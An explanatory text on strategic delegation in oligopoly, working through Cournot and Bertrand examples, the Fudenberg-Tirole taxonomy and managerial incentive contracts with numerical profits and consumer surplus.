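# Strategic substitutes, strategic complements and the choice between tougher and softer delegates

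## Why a principal might want a delegate with different goals

Strategic delegation means sending someone with different goals from one's own into a contest in order to change what the rivals do. The principal is the party whose interests are at stake, and the delegate is the person, firm or program that acts for it. In economics, the principal is usually a company's owner and the delegate is usually its manager. The usual puzzle is that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about something else.

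Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, start from an old complaint about economic theory, that real firms do not seem to maximise profit. William Baumol suggested in 1958 that they maximise sales instead. One explanation is that managers pursue their own interests when owners cannot monitor them. Fershtman and Judd offer another, that owners deliberately give managers goals other than maximising profit because of the effect on competitors.

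Pay contracts of this kind do exist. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, read large American companies' 2004 statements to shareholders on executive pay and found market share among the criteria at General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Merrill Lynch listed it in the same passage as its promise to maximise shareholder value. Ritz links such contracts to the car industry's heavy discounting at the time, which averaged $7,032 a vehicle at General Motors in June 2005. He concedes that his evidence is selective. The statements also don't show why the boards rewarded market share. A board might do so simply because it expects a large share now to bring profit later.

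A contract can influence a rival only if it works as a commitment, meaning a choice made before the contest that rivals can observe and that is hard to reverse. The idea that binding oneself can be an advantage comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which says that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", a line he repeats in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993). *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the article that became the book's second chapter, gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to its buyer, who bargains through an agent. The agent's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the agent gets the house for $16,000, provided that the seller knows all this and has not already made a binding commitment of his own.

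### The two-stage game

Fershtman and Judd model the idea as a game with two firms and two stages. In the first stage, both owners simultaneously choose what their managers will be paid for. In the second, the managers, each knowing both contracts, simultaneously choose outputs or prices. The owners do not intervene again. After the goods have sold, they observe revenue and profit and pay the managers what they owe. "Owner" covers anyone who wants to maximize the firm's expected profit, including a board of directors or a chief executive who hires a sales manager.

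The manager is useful because he learns the state of demand and costs after signing the contract, while the owner never sees it directly. If the owner wrote an output figure into the contract, that knowledge would go unused. An unusual contract also costs the owner no more than an ordinary one, because the owner adjusts the fixed part of the salary until the whole package is worth what the manager could earn elsewhere. A change in what the bonus rewards therefore affects the owner only through the manager's conduct in the market.

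The assumption that the managers know each other's contracts is strong. Fershtman and Judd defend it by arguing that firms seldom rewrite such contracts, and that managers who meet repeatedly would work out each other's incentives anyway.

Solving the game means working backwards, from how the managers will act under any given pair of contracts to which contracts the owners will write. This requires three ideas. A *best response* is a player's best action given a particular action by the other, such as a commuter taking the tunnel when the bridge is jammed. A *reaction curve* gives a player's best response to each action the rival might take. For example, someone invited to a shared supper may plan to cook for six if her friend brings nothing, for three if he brings a salad and for nobody if he brings a lasagne. In a *Nash equilibrium* each player's action is a best response to the other's,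 so neither gains by changing alone. Everyone driving on the right is an example, because no single driver does better by switching to the left.

### A market in which firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms make the same product and choose their outputs at the same time, which economists call quantity or Cournot competition. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. In the baseline case, both managers care only about profit, as their owners do.

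If firm one makes q₁ units and firm two makes q₂, firm one's profit is

q₁ × (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 20) = q₁ × (80 − q₁ − q₂).

A little more output has two effects on this sum. Firm one earns the margin, 80 − q₁ − q₂, on the extra unit, but the price falls by 1 on the q₁ units that it was selling already. The net gain is 80 − 2q₁ − q₂, and firm one should expand until that gain reaches zero. Its reaction curve is therefore

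q₁ = 40 − q₂/2.

Against an idle rival firm one makes 40 units; against a rival making 20 it makes 30; against a rival making 40 it makes 20. The curve slopes down, by half a unit for every unit the rival adds. Firm two has the same curve with the labels exchanged, and the two cross where q = 40 − q/2, at 26.7 units each. Total output is then 53.3 and the price 46.7. Each firm makes 26.7 on each of 26.7 units, a profit of 711. (For any straight-line demand, with price equal to a − bQ and a unit cost of c, the price comes to (a + 2c)/3 and each firm's profit to (a − c)²/9b.)

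This is an equilibrium. For example, if firm one raised its output to 30 while firm two stayed at 26.7, the price would drop to 43.3 and firm one's profit to 700.

### A market in which firms choose prices

In the second market, the firms sell somewhat different products, such as two brands of coffee, and choose their prices at the same time, which is called price or Bertrand competition. Each firm sells 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, again at a unit cost of 20. If a firm raises its price by 1, it loses two sales and its rival gains one.

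Firm one's profit is (p₁ − 20) × (100 − 2p₁ + p₂). Raising the price by a small step brings in that much more on every unit sold, of which there are 100 − 2p₁ + p₂, and forfeits the margin on two units for each 1 added to the price, which is 2 × (p₁ − 20). The gain and the loss balance at

p₁ = 35 + p₂/4.

Firm one charges 45 if the rival charges 40 and 50 if the rival charges 60, so its reaction curve slopes up. The two firms' curves cross at a price of 46.7, where each firm sells 53.3 units and earns 1,422.

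With these numbers, the price happens to be the same in both markets, which is convenient. Profit is double in the second because each firm sells twice as much. A single owner of both firms would charge 60 in either market, which gives a ceiling for comparing other outcomes.

| | Quantity market | Price market |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | price = 100 − total output | sales = 100 − 2 × own price + rival's price |
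| Unit cost | 20 | 20 |
| Reaction curve | 40 − ½ × rival's output | 35 + ¼ × rival's price |
| Equilibrium price | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Output of each firm | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Profit of each firm | 711 | 1,422 |
| Price under a single owner | 60 | 60 |
| Profit of each firm under a single owner | 800 | 1,600 |

### Substitutes and complements, tough and soft

Actions are *strategic substitutes* when one player doing more makes its rival want to do less, and *strategic complements* when it makes the rival want to do more. Outputs in the first market are substitutes, and so is cooking for the shared supper. Prices in the second market are complements, and so is the volume of talk in a crowded restaurant, where one loud table makes people at the next table raise their voices.

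Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, define strategic substitutes and complements by how aggressive play, such as a higher output or a lower price, changes the rival's *marginal* profit, meaning the rival's gain from being a little more aggressive itself. Aggression lowers that gain under substitutes and raises it under complements. In the quantity market, firm two gains 80 − 2q₂ − q₁ from a further unit, so each unit that firm one adds reduces that gain by 1. In the price market, firm two gains 140 − 4p₂ + p₁ from a higher price. When firm one cuts its price, that gain shrinks, so cutting its own price becomes more attractive to firm two.

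Whether decisions are strategic substitutes or complements depends on the slope of a firm's best response to its rival's choice. The 1983 working-paper version of *Multimarket Oligopoly* points out that either case can arise with either prices or quantities. Outputs can be complements, for example, when demand has constant elasticity, so that a one per cent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage.

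Toughness describes how an action affects the rival's payoff, not how the rival responds. Conduct is *tough* if it lowers the rival's payoff, and *soft* if it raises it, compared with what a delegate sharing the principal's goals would do. Work on commitment, such as *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984), uses these terms. A divorce lawyer is tough if she fights for cutlery the client would have given up, and soft if she gives up a car the client would have contested.

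In the quantity market, the tough manager produces more. Near the equilibrium, each extra unit costs the rival about 26.7, because it lowers the price by 1 on everything the rival sells. In the price market, the tough manager charges less. A soft manager who charges 1 more gives the rival one extra sale with a margin of 26.7. Raising quantity is therefore tough but raising price is soft, which is a common source of confusion.

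### How the wrong goal earns more profit

In the earlier quantity market, firm one's owner can gain by basing the manager's bonus three quarters on profit and one quarter on sales revenue. Because revenue doesn't subtract costs, this manager behaves as if a unit cost 15 instead of 20, and his reaction curve moves out to 42.5 − q₂/2. Firm two's manager, who knows about the contract and still cares only about profit, cuts output from 26.7 to 25, while firm one produces 30. The price settles at 45. At the true cost of 20, firm one's profit is 750, which is 39 more than it would have been under a manager who cared only about profit. Firm two's profit falls from 711 to 625.

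The whole gain comes from firm two cutting its output. As the earlier check showed, if firm two stays at 26.7 units, firm one earns only 700 by producing 30. Fershtman and Judd note more generally that distorting a manager's incentives would bring no gain if the rival's manager did not react, and that a monopolist, with no rival to influence, wants its manager to maximise profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise finds that owners in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, do not end up with profit-maximising firms.

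Firm one could not get the same result by keeping its profit-minded manager and having him announce an output of 30, because he would not stick to it. If firm two believed him and made 25, his best response would be to cut back to 27.5 units, for a profit of 756. Firm two can work this out too, so it has no reason to limit its output to 25. It can believe the manager with the odd contract, because his different goal makes 30 the output he himself prefers when firm two makes 25.

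So far only one owner has appointed a manager with different goals, and the calculation changes when both do. In the price market, the useful manager is softer than the owner. Anyone appointing a delegate, whether a manager, a negotiator or a pricing program, has to decide whether to make it tougher than themselves, softer, or neither. To decide, they need to know how rivals will respond, how far the delegate's goals should differ from their own, what will hold the delegate to those goals, and whether rivals will notice. By the end, a reader should be able to answer these questions for a particular contest and recognise when a delegate who shares the principal's goals is the better choice.

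## The rule for choosing a tougher or a softer delegate

To choose between a tougher and a softer delegate, a principal needs to know whether the principal gains or loses when the rival does more, and whether the rival does more or less when the delegate does more. Multiplying the signs of these two effects shows whether the delegate should do more or less than the principal would.

### Why a small change of goals pays

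A delegate who shares the principal's goals chooses the action that is best for the principal given what the rival is doing, so a small change in that action barely lowers the principal's payoff. The rival, however, chooses its action to suit itself. That action isn't the one the principal would most like it to take, so even a small change in it matters to the principal.

In the quantity market, each firm makes 26.7 units. If firm one's manager makes 0.1 units more and firm two does not respond, firm one loses 0.01. Firm two, however, responds by cutting 0.05 units, which raises the price and adds 1.34 to firm one's profit. For a whole extra unit, the loss is 1 and the gain is 13.8. The loss grows with the square of the increase in output, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small first increase always raises profit if the rival moves in a helpful direction.

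In symbols, let a₁ be the delegate's action, a₂ the rival's action and Π₁ the principal's payoff. The rival's own goals have not changed, so a₂ is always the rival's best response to a₁. When a change in the delegate's goals raises a₁ a little, the principal's payoff changes, for each unit of a₁, by

∂Π₁/∂a₁ + (∂Π₁/∂a₂ × slope of the rival's reaction curve).

The term ∂Π₁/∂a₁ is the effect of the delegate's action if the rival stays put. It starts at zero, because a delegate with the principal's goals has already gone to the point where a little more makes no difference. (Economists call this step the envelope theorem.) What remains is the rule:

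gain from raising a₁ = (effect of the rival's action on the principal) × (slope of the rival's reaction curve).

The principal wants a delegate who does more than the principal would if the product of the rival's effect on the principal's profit and the slope of the rival's response is positive, and less if it is negative. In the quantity market, an extra unit from firm two lowers firm one's profit by 26.7 and the slope is −½, so the product is +13.3 for each unit of output. In the price market, a rise of 1 in firm two's price raises firm one's profit by 26.7 and the slope is +¼, so the product is +6.7. Both managers should therefore do more, which means producing more in the quantity market, a tough choice, and charging a higher price in the price market, a soft one.

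The rule depends on the slope of the rival's reaction curve, while the slope of the delegate's own curve affects only the size of the result. For example, the contract that rewarded revenue moved firm one's curve out by 2.5 units, but firm one's output rose by 3.3 because firm two cut its own output, which made it worthwhile for firm one's manager to expand further.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that this reasoning is very general. In almost every game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, and for almost every kind of distortion (altruism, spite, concern for status), some degree of it raises a player's true payoff through its effect on opponents. They conclude that players can generally gain by hiring delegates whose preferences differ from their own. The main theorem assumes that opponents see those preferences perfectly,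 and it does not determine which direction of distortion helps. If a little altruism towards the rival helps, a little spite hurts, and vice versa, so the principal still has to work out which one the delegate should have.

### Four kinds of contest

The rival's action can help or hurt the principal, and the rival's reaction curve can slope up or down, which makes four cases. Competition in outputs and competition in prices are two of them.

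Arms purchases can be a third example. Suppose that two neighbouring countries each buy more missiles the more the other has. The neighbour's missiles are a threat, so their effect is negative, and its reaction curve slopes up, so the product of the two signs is negative. Each country would do better with a defence minister who buys slightly fewer missiles than the head of government would, because the neighbour then buys fewer too. If the neighbour would instead give up when outgunned, its reaction curve slopes down and the rule again favours a hawkish minister.

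The fourth case is work on a shared good. Two farmers maintain the drainage ditch between their fields. Each benefits from the other's digging but digs less when the other digs more, so the product is negative again. A farmer gains by sending a foreman who minds flooding less than he does, because the neighbour will dig more to make up part of the shortfall. That foreman is tough because he digs less, which leaves the neighbour worse off.

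| Contest | Effect on the principal when the rival does more | Slope of the rival's curve | Product | What the delegate should do | Tougher or softer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Bad (−) | Down (−) | + | Produce more | Tougher |
| Prices | Good (+) | Up (+) | + | Charge more | Softer |
| Arms that provoke arms | Bad (−) | Up (+) | − | Buy fewer arms | Softer |
| Work on a shared good | Good (+) | Down (−) | − | Contribute less | Tougher |

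The last two columns of the table show that the principal does better with a tougher delegate under strategic substitutes and a softer one under strategic complements. This rule holds because in each of these contests the players affect each other in the same direction. If each player's action hurts the other, being tough means doing more, which benefits the principal when the rival responds by doing less. If each player's action helps the other, being tough means doing less, which benefits the principal when the rival responds by doing more. Both responses occur when the rival's reaction curve slopes down, as it does under strategic substitutes.

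Ellison (2022), in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, states this "same direction" condition and mentions a game in which it might fail, where one firm chooses a price and the other a quantity. In the price market, if firm one sets its price as before but firm two commits to an output, firm two's best output is 30 + p₁/2. This slopes up, so under the one-line version firm one should choose a soft manager. But firm two's output hurts firm one, so the full product is negative, and firm one should want a tough manager, who sets a lower price. When the condition is in doubt, it's safer to use the full product. The labels "price" and "quantity" are also unreliable guides because, as Ellison points out, price competition does not always produce strategic complements. In some contests the two players' curves slope in opposite directions, so each principal has to look at the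 rival player's curve.

### Top dogs, puppy dogs, fat cats and the lean and hungry look

Fudenberg and Tirole apply the same reasoning to any *investment*, a word Ellison uses for any costly commitment, such as a factory or an advertising campaign.

Suppose that firm one can buy a machine that cuts its unit cost from 20 to 15. In the quantity market, the machine adds 140 to its profit if firm two doesn't know about it and 189 if firm two does, because firm two then cuts its output. If the machine costs 160, it is worth buying only if firm two will know about it. In the price market, the machine adds 279 in secret but only 260 in public, because firm two responds by lowering its price. At a cost of 270, firm one should turn down the machine if firm two would know about it, even though buying it in secret would be profitable. Ellison concludes more generally that firms that compete on price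 may pass up profitable technology, while firms that compete on quantity may buy technology that does not cover its cost.

A firm that expects its rival to stay in the market is *accommodating* it, and wants to influence how the rival competes. A firm that wants to keep its rival out is practising *deterrence*. Fudenberg and Tirole name the four ways of using an investment. Under accommodation, "more" and "less" in the table are relative to what the firm would invest if the rival could not see the investment. Under deterrence, they are relative to what a monopolist facing no threat would invest.

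| Strategy | Effect of the investment | What the firm does | When it suits | The same strategy with a delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top dog | Makes the firm tough | Invests more | Deterrence; accommodation with substitutes | Add a goal that makes the delegate fight, such as a sales bonus |
| Lean and hungry look | Makes the firm soft | Invests less | Deterrence; accommodation with substitutes | Remove a goal that would make the delegate hold back |
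| Puppy dog | Makes the firm tough | Invests less | Accommodation with complements | Leave out the sales bonus |
| Fat cat | Makes the firm soft | Invests more | Accommodation with complements | Add a goal that makes the delegate gentler, such as a bonus for high margins |

For someone choosing a delegate, the four strategies reduce to two. The top dog and the lean and hungry look both produce a tougher delegate, and the puppy dog and the fat cat both produce a softer one. Within each pair, the strategies differ only in whether the principal invests more or less.

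*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page, illustrates the names with Philips's 1982 decision on whether to build a compact disc pressing plant in the United States, with Sony as a possible rival. As a top dog, Philips would build a big plant to keep Sony out, while as a fat cat it would build a small one to avoid threatening Sony. The small plant makes sense only if Philips expects Sony to show restraint in return.

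Ellison's version of the accommodation result assumes that the investment affects the rival only by changing how the firm behaves. Many investments break this assumption. If a firm lobbies successfully for a lower tax on the whole industry's profits, its rival is better off, which makes the lobbying "soft", but nobody's price changes and there is no strategic gain. A delegate's contract fits the assumption better than most investments, because what the delegate wants affects the rival only through what the delegate does.

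### Keeping a rival out

Deterrence is simpler than accommodation because, as Ellison says, it is "just about hurting your rival". A rival enters if it expects to earn more than the cost of entry, so the incumbent only has to push the rival's expected profit below that cost. Whether the rival would have backed off or responded in kind after entering doesn't matter.

With strategic substitutes, deterrence and accommodation both favour a tough delegate. In the quantity market, a manager with a quarter of his bonus based on revenue raises firm one's profit and lowers firm two's from 711 to 625, which would keep firm two out if entry cost 650. With strategic complements, the two aims conflict. If firm one's manager has the same contract in the price market, he charges 44 and firm two charges 46. Firm one then earns 1,392, which is 30 less than with an ordinary manager, so the contract is a mistake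 if firm two will be in the market anyway. But firm two earns only 1,352, which may be low enough to keep it out, depending on the cost of entry. Three examples cover the cases that Ellison takes from the economist Joe Bain.

If entry costs 1,500, firm two stays out even when firm one has an ordinary manager, because it would make only 1,422. Bain called such entry *blockaded*. Firm one then has no rival to influence, so it should want a manager who shares its goals.

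If entry costs 1,400, firm two enters against the ordinary manager, who cares only about profit, but stays out against the tough one. When firm two stays out, firm one sells 150 minus 1.5 times its price, which is what it would sell in the original market if firm two charged too much to sell anything. The tough manager then charges 57.5 and makes 2,391. The ordinary manager would make 2,400 as a monopolist, but firm two would enter against him and firm one would make only 1,422. The tough manager's contract therefore costs the owner 9 in monopoly profit but prevents the larger loss from entry.

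If entry costs only 500, firm one does better to let firm two in and appoint a soft manager. A manager aggressive enough to keep firm two out would put so much weight on sales that, even without a competitor, he would charge about 19, below the unit cost of 20.

The same conflict arises over bundling. Ellison describes a model by the economist Michael Whinston in which a firm has a monopoly on one product, such as phones, and faces a rival in another, such as headphones. If the firm sells the two only as a bundle, it loses the profit on a phone whenever it loses a headphone buyer, so it competes for headphone buyers as though headphones cost less to make. This may keep a rival out of the headphone market. But if the rival is staying and the two firms compete on price, the bundle only leads the rival to cut its prices too.

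Economists have made mistakes by confusing the two aims. The 1983 version of *Multimarket Oligopoly* contrasts its finding that firms facing strategic complements will invest too little in fixed costs with earlier studies, which always emphasised excess capacity. Those studies looked at potential entrants' *total* profit, which determines whether they enter. But how hard an established rival competes depends on its *marginal* profit, and an investment can lower one kind of profit while raising the other.

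### Loyal customers

Fudenberg and Tirole's advertising model explains how a firm becomes a fat cat. A firm that is alone in its market advertises to win customers. Some of those customers then stop reading advertisements, so when a second firm enters, they keep buying from the first without considering the newcomer. The first firm must charge all its customers the same price. The more loyal customers it has, the more it loses by cutting its price to compete for the rest, so it sets a higher price. The newcomer sees this and also charges more.

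Suppose that advertising in the price market makes a fifth of customers loyal to firm one, so that they consider no other brand. Firm one's price rises from 46.7 to 48.9, and firm two's from 46.7 to 47.2. Firm one's profit, before the cost of advertising, rises by 163. Only about 13 of that comes from firm two's higher price; the rest comes from having loyal customers. The strategic motive is a reason to advertise somewhat more, but here it is a small part of the case for advertising.

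Loyal customers hurt the newcomer because it can no longer sell to them, but they also help it because its rival competes less aggressively for everyone else. With the figures above, the harm is larger and firm two's profit falls from 1,422 to 1,186, so heavy advertising would also help to keep it out.

Fudenberg and Tirole point out the opposite possibility, which is more likely when the two brands are nearly identical. Without loyal customers, two identical brands would drive the price down to cost, and a newcomer could expect to earn nothing. If the established firm has a loyal following, it would rather keep its price up than fight, and the newcomer can undercut it at a profit. To keep the newcomer out, the established firm therefore has to be "lean and hungry", advertising less than a monopolist facing no threat of entry would, so that its threat to cut prices remains believable. It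 should be a "fat cat" only if it plans to accept the newcomer's entry.

### An old technology worth protecting

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model of research, an established firm first decides how much to spend on improving its present technology. Then it and a challenger both research a much better one. If only one of them succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, competition wipes out their profits, and if neither does, the established firm carries on as before.

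The firms' research efforts here are strategic substitutes, because success is worth less to each firm the more likely the other is to succeed. The established firm also gains less from a discovery than the challenger does, since the discovery would partly replace profits it already has, and improving the old technology widens this gap.

In an invented example, the new technology is worth 100 to a sole discoverer, and a firm must spend 100a² to have a probability *a* of success. If the old technology earns 20, the established firm has a 25 per cent chance of success and the challenger has a 37.5 per cent chance. If the established firm improves the old technology until it earns 40, its own chance drops to 18 per cent, and the challenger raises its chance to 41 per cent because its competitor is now less likely to succeed.

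Investing in the old technology therefore makes the firm soft in a contest where softness doesn't help it. The firm should invest less than it would if the challenger could not observe the investment, whether it hopes to deter the challenger or only to slow it down. Similarly, an owner appointing a head of research should keep the old product's profits out of the bonus. Someone who is paid for those profits will search less hard for a product to replace the old one, and the challenger will notice.

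### How good news can lower profit

A firm's toughness can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Multimarket Oligopoly* contains an example, which Harks and von Falkenhausen (2016) restate with all its figures in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*.

Firm A can sell as much as it likes in an outside market at a price of 50. It also shares a second market with firm B, where the price is 200 minus their total output. Making q units in total costs a firm ½q², so each further unit costs more than the last. At first, firm A sells nothing outside, and each firm sells 50 units in the shared market at a price of 100. Each makes a profit of 100 × 50 − ½ × 50² = 3,750.

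Then the outside price rises to 55. Firm A now sells 8 units outside and 47 in the shared market. Firm B expands to 51 units, and the shared-market price rises to 102. Firm A's revenue is 440 from outside and 4,794 from the shared market, and its 55 units cost 1,512.5 to make. Its profit is 3,721.5, which is 28.5 lower than before, although it sells more units in total and gets a higher price in both markets. Firm B's profit rises to 3,901.5.

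With the higher outside price, each unit firm A sells in the shared market now costs it 55 in lost outside sales, up from 50. This makes firm A softer, and firm B responds by selling 51 units there instead of 50. If firm B had stayed at 50, firm A would have sold 47.5 units in the shared market and 7.5 outside, and its profit would have risen by 18.75. Firm B's extra unit costs firm A 47.25, which more than cancels that gain. If the two had been competing in strategic complements, firm B would have become softer too, and firm A's profit would have risen by more than if firm B had not responded.

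In this example, the loss is under 1 per cent of profit. Harks and von Falkenhausen show that with straight-line demand and unit costs that never fall as output grows, a rise in prices can reduce a firm's profit by at most 25 per cent, or 6.25 per cent when there are only two firms. These limits depend on the shape of demand, and Harks and von Falkenhausen give an example with curved demand in which a price rise eliminates a firm's profit.

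Firm A could have avoided the loss by putting the shared market under a separate manager, telling him to keep treating each unit as costing 50, and letting firm B know. He would sell 50 units, as before, and firm B would have no reason to expand. Firm A's other division would sell 5 units outside that market at 55. The company would earn 3,762.5, more than it made before the price rose, even though the manager would be wrong about what a unit now costs it.

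## How far to lean, worked through managers' pay

The rule shows which way a delegate's goals should differ from the principal's, but not by how much. For firms, the usual answer comes from a model of managers' pay that the economist John Vickers published in 1985 and that Fershtman and Judd and Sklivas developed in 1987. The owner offers a bonus in proportion to

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

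and chooses the incentive weight α. With α at 1 the manager cares only about profit, and with α at 0 only about revenue. The model also allows weights outside this range. If α is 1.2, the bonus is 1.2 times profit minus 0.2 times revenue, so a sale that brings in no profit costs the manager money.

### Why the weight works like a change in cost

Profit is revenue minus costs. A manager who sells q units at a price p, each costing c to make, therefore maximises

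α(pq − cq) + (1 − α)pq = pq − αcq = (p − αc)q.

A manager who cared only about profit would maximise the same thing if each unit cost αc instead of c. The incentive weight has no other effect on what the manager does. This is why the earlier manager, whose weight was 0.75, acted as though a unit cost 15 instead of 20. A weight of 1.5 would make him act as though it cost 30. In the two running markets, firm one's reaction curves become

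q₁ = 50 − 10α − q₂/2 and p₁ = 25 + 10α + p₂/4.

Changing α shifts the curve without changing its slope. A lower α makes the manager tougher in both markets, because a firm with lower costs produces more and charges less.

Owners can get the same effect in other ways. Vickers's own contract rewards the number of units sold. Ritz shows that this is equivalent to a revenue bonus, so paying 5 for each unit sold has the same effect as a weight of 0.75. Ritz adds that a manager who overestimates demand would behave the same way. In the quantity market, a manager who thinks the price is 105 minus total output, when it is really 100 minus total output, chooses the same outputs as one who thinks a unit costs 15, so an owner could hire the overoptimistic manager and pay him on profit alone.

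### The quantity market

Suppose that firm two's manager cares only about profit, so his reaction curve is still 40 − q₁/2. If he knows firm one's contract (a secret one would not move him), firm two will end up somewhere on that curve, and firm one's owner can choose where. Firm one's true profit is

q₁ × (80 − q₁ − (40 − q₁/2)) = q₁ × (40 − q₁/2),

which is highest at 40 units. Firm two then makes 20. For firm one's manager to choose 40 when firm two makes 20, 50 − 10α − 10 must equal 40, so α is 0. The owner should reward revenue alone.

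The price falls to 40. Firm one's profit rises from 711 to 800 and firm two's falls from 711 to 400. If firm two had stayed at 26.7 units, firm one's profit would have fallen by 178 when it made 13.3 more units. Firm two's cut of 6.7 units adds 267 to firm one's profit, for a net gain of 89.

An owner who could set output first and let the rival respond would choose the same 40 units. Economists call such a firm a Stackelberg leader. Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, credits Vickers with showing that a lone delegating owner gets the leader's outcome, and finds the same when firms compete on price. Both results require that exactly one owner delegates in this way.

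Firm two's owner can do the same sums. With the running figures, Fershtman and Judd's formula for firm one's best weight, given firm two's, is

α₁ = 0.25 − α₂/4.

An owner's best weight on profit, α, is 0 against a manager who cares only about profit and 0.25 against one who cares only about revenue, so an owner facing a tougher rival leans slightly less toward revenue. When both owners choose their best weight, α is 0.2 for each. Each manager then acts as though a unit cost 4 and makes 32 units. The price drops to 36, and each owner earns 512.

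More generally, when the price is a − bQ, the equilibrium weight is 1 − (a − c)/(5c). The weight is a poor guide to how tough the managers are, because it depends heavily on cost. If a unit cost 10 instead of 20, the weight would be −0.8, so the contract would penalise profit. The contract's reduction in the perceived cost of a unit would change much less, from 16 to 18.

### The prisoner's dilemma

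Both owners now earn 199 less than if they had paid their managers on profit alone, but neither would earn more by being the only one to switch back. An owner who returns to a weight of 1 while the rival stays at 0.2 earns 455 instead of 512. If the rival returned to 1 first, the other owner would do best to reward revenue alone and earn 800. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because each owner does better by being tough whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither were tough.

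If the two owners could make a binding agreement, they would both set α at 2, which makes their managers softer, instead of appointing the tougher managers they each choose independently. Each manager would then act as though a unit cost 40, output would fall to 20 units per firm and each owner would earn 800.

Fershtman and Judd raise a serious objection to their own result. If demand and costs were certain, each owner could order the manager to make 26.7 units. A manager under such an order would not respond to the other firm's contract, so the other owner's best response would be to order 26.7 units too. Each owner would then earn 711. The outcome with revenue bonuses would still be an equilibrium, but owners who understood the game would have good reason to settle on the more profitable one. Fershtman and Judd answer that owners face uncertainty and want managers to adjust output as conditions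 change. The dilemma is therefore most convincing where owners need their managers' judgement.

The order of events matters too. Kim and Kwon (2017), in *Strategic delegation and second mover advantage in duopoly*, consider a market in which firm one signs its contract and sets its output before firm two does either. In that case both owners pay on profit alone, because firm one's manager already has the advantage of moving first and firm two's contract comes too late to affect firm one's output. If both owners instead sign at the same time and the managers then choose outputs in turn, firm one's owner still pays on profit alone, but firm two's owner gains by appointing a very tough manager, because firm one's manager knows about him before choosing. With the running figures, firm two makes 40 units to firm one's 26.7 and earns 533 to firm one's 356, although its manager moves second.

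### The price market

Now suppose that the firms compete on price and that firm two's manager again cares only about profit, so he charges 35 + p₁/4. Firm one's true profit is

(p₁ − 20) × (100 − 2p₁ + 35 + p₁/4) = (p₁ − 20) × (135 − 1.75p₁),

which is highest at a price of 48.6. The weight that leads the manager to charge this is about 1.18, which makes him act as though a unit cost 23.6. Firm two responds by charging 47.1.

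Firm one's profit rises from 1,422 to 1,429, but firm two's rises to 1,473. Firm two gains about 51, eight times as much as firm one, whose owner softened its manager. Firm one loses sales by charging more and benefits only because firm two raises its price by about 0.5. Firm two picks up many of the customers firm one loses, and at a slightly higher price than before. Scrimitore also finds that, with any number of firms competing on price, those that pay managers on profit alone earn more than those that soften their managers.

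Each owner would therefore rather have the other one soften, but softening still raises an owner's own profit. If firm two's owner has already softened, firm one's owner earns 1,474 by paying the manager on profit alone and 1,481 by softening as well. When both owners choose their best weight, each again chooses about 1.18. Both firms then charge 49.1 and earn 1,481 each.

Both owners earn more than they would with ordinary managers, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. They still earn well below the 1,600 each they would get at the joint optimum, a price of 60. As in the quantity market, they would need weights of 2 to reach it. But at those weights, either owner could earn 1,729 by switching to a weight of about 1.2 while the other firm kept its high price.

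Fershtman and Judd suggest that their theory may be more relevant to markets like this one. Since the distorted contracts raise both firms' profits, the owners have no reason to prefer giving their managers fixed orders. But an owner who acts alone gains less than half of one per cent of profit, against 12.5 per cent in the quantity market. If such a contract cost even 7 more to write and enforce than an ordinary one, the owner would do better with the ordinary one.

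### What customers gain or lose

In the table, consumer surplus is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| Market | Who departs from profit-only pay | α | Price | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither owner | 1 and 1 | 46.7 | 711 and 711 | 1,422 |
| Quantity | Firm one's owner | 0 and 1 | 40 | 800 and 400 | 1,800 |
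| Quantity | Both owners | 0.2 and 0.2 | 36 | 512 and 512 | 2,048 |
| Quantity | Both, by binding agreement | 2 and 2 | 60 | 800 and 800 | 800 |
| Price | Neither owner | 1 and 1 | 46.7 | 1,422 and 1,422 | 2,844 |
| Price | Firm one's owner | 1.18 and 1 | 48.6 and 47.1 | 1,429 and 1,473 | 2,720 |
| Price | Both owners | 1.18 and 1.18 | 49.1 | 1,481 and 1,481 | 2,592 |
| Price | Both, by binding agreement | 2 and 2 | 60 | 1,600 and 1,600 | 1,600 |

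In the quantity market, when both owners toughen their managers, customers gain 626 and the owners together lose 398. In the price market, when both owners soften their managers, customers lose 253, more than twice what the owners gain. Sklivas likewise concludes that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards collusion. A regulator should therefore worry more about managers' contracts that discourage sales than about those that reward them.

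Fershtman and Judd find a further benefit in the quantity market when one firm has lower costs. Suppose firm two's unit cost is 30 while firm one's is still 20. With profit-only pay, firm one makes 30 units and firm two makes 20. When both owners choose their best weights, firm one makes 40 units and firm two still makes 20, so all the extra output comes from the lower-cost firm.

### Uncertain costs and more competitors

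Uncertainty about demand has little effect on the equilibrium weight in the quantity market. If owners do not know how high demand will be, they use average demand. Uncertainty about costs, however, moves the weight closer to 1.

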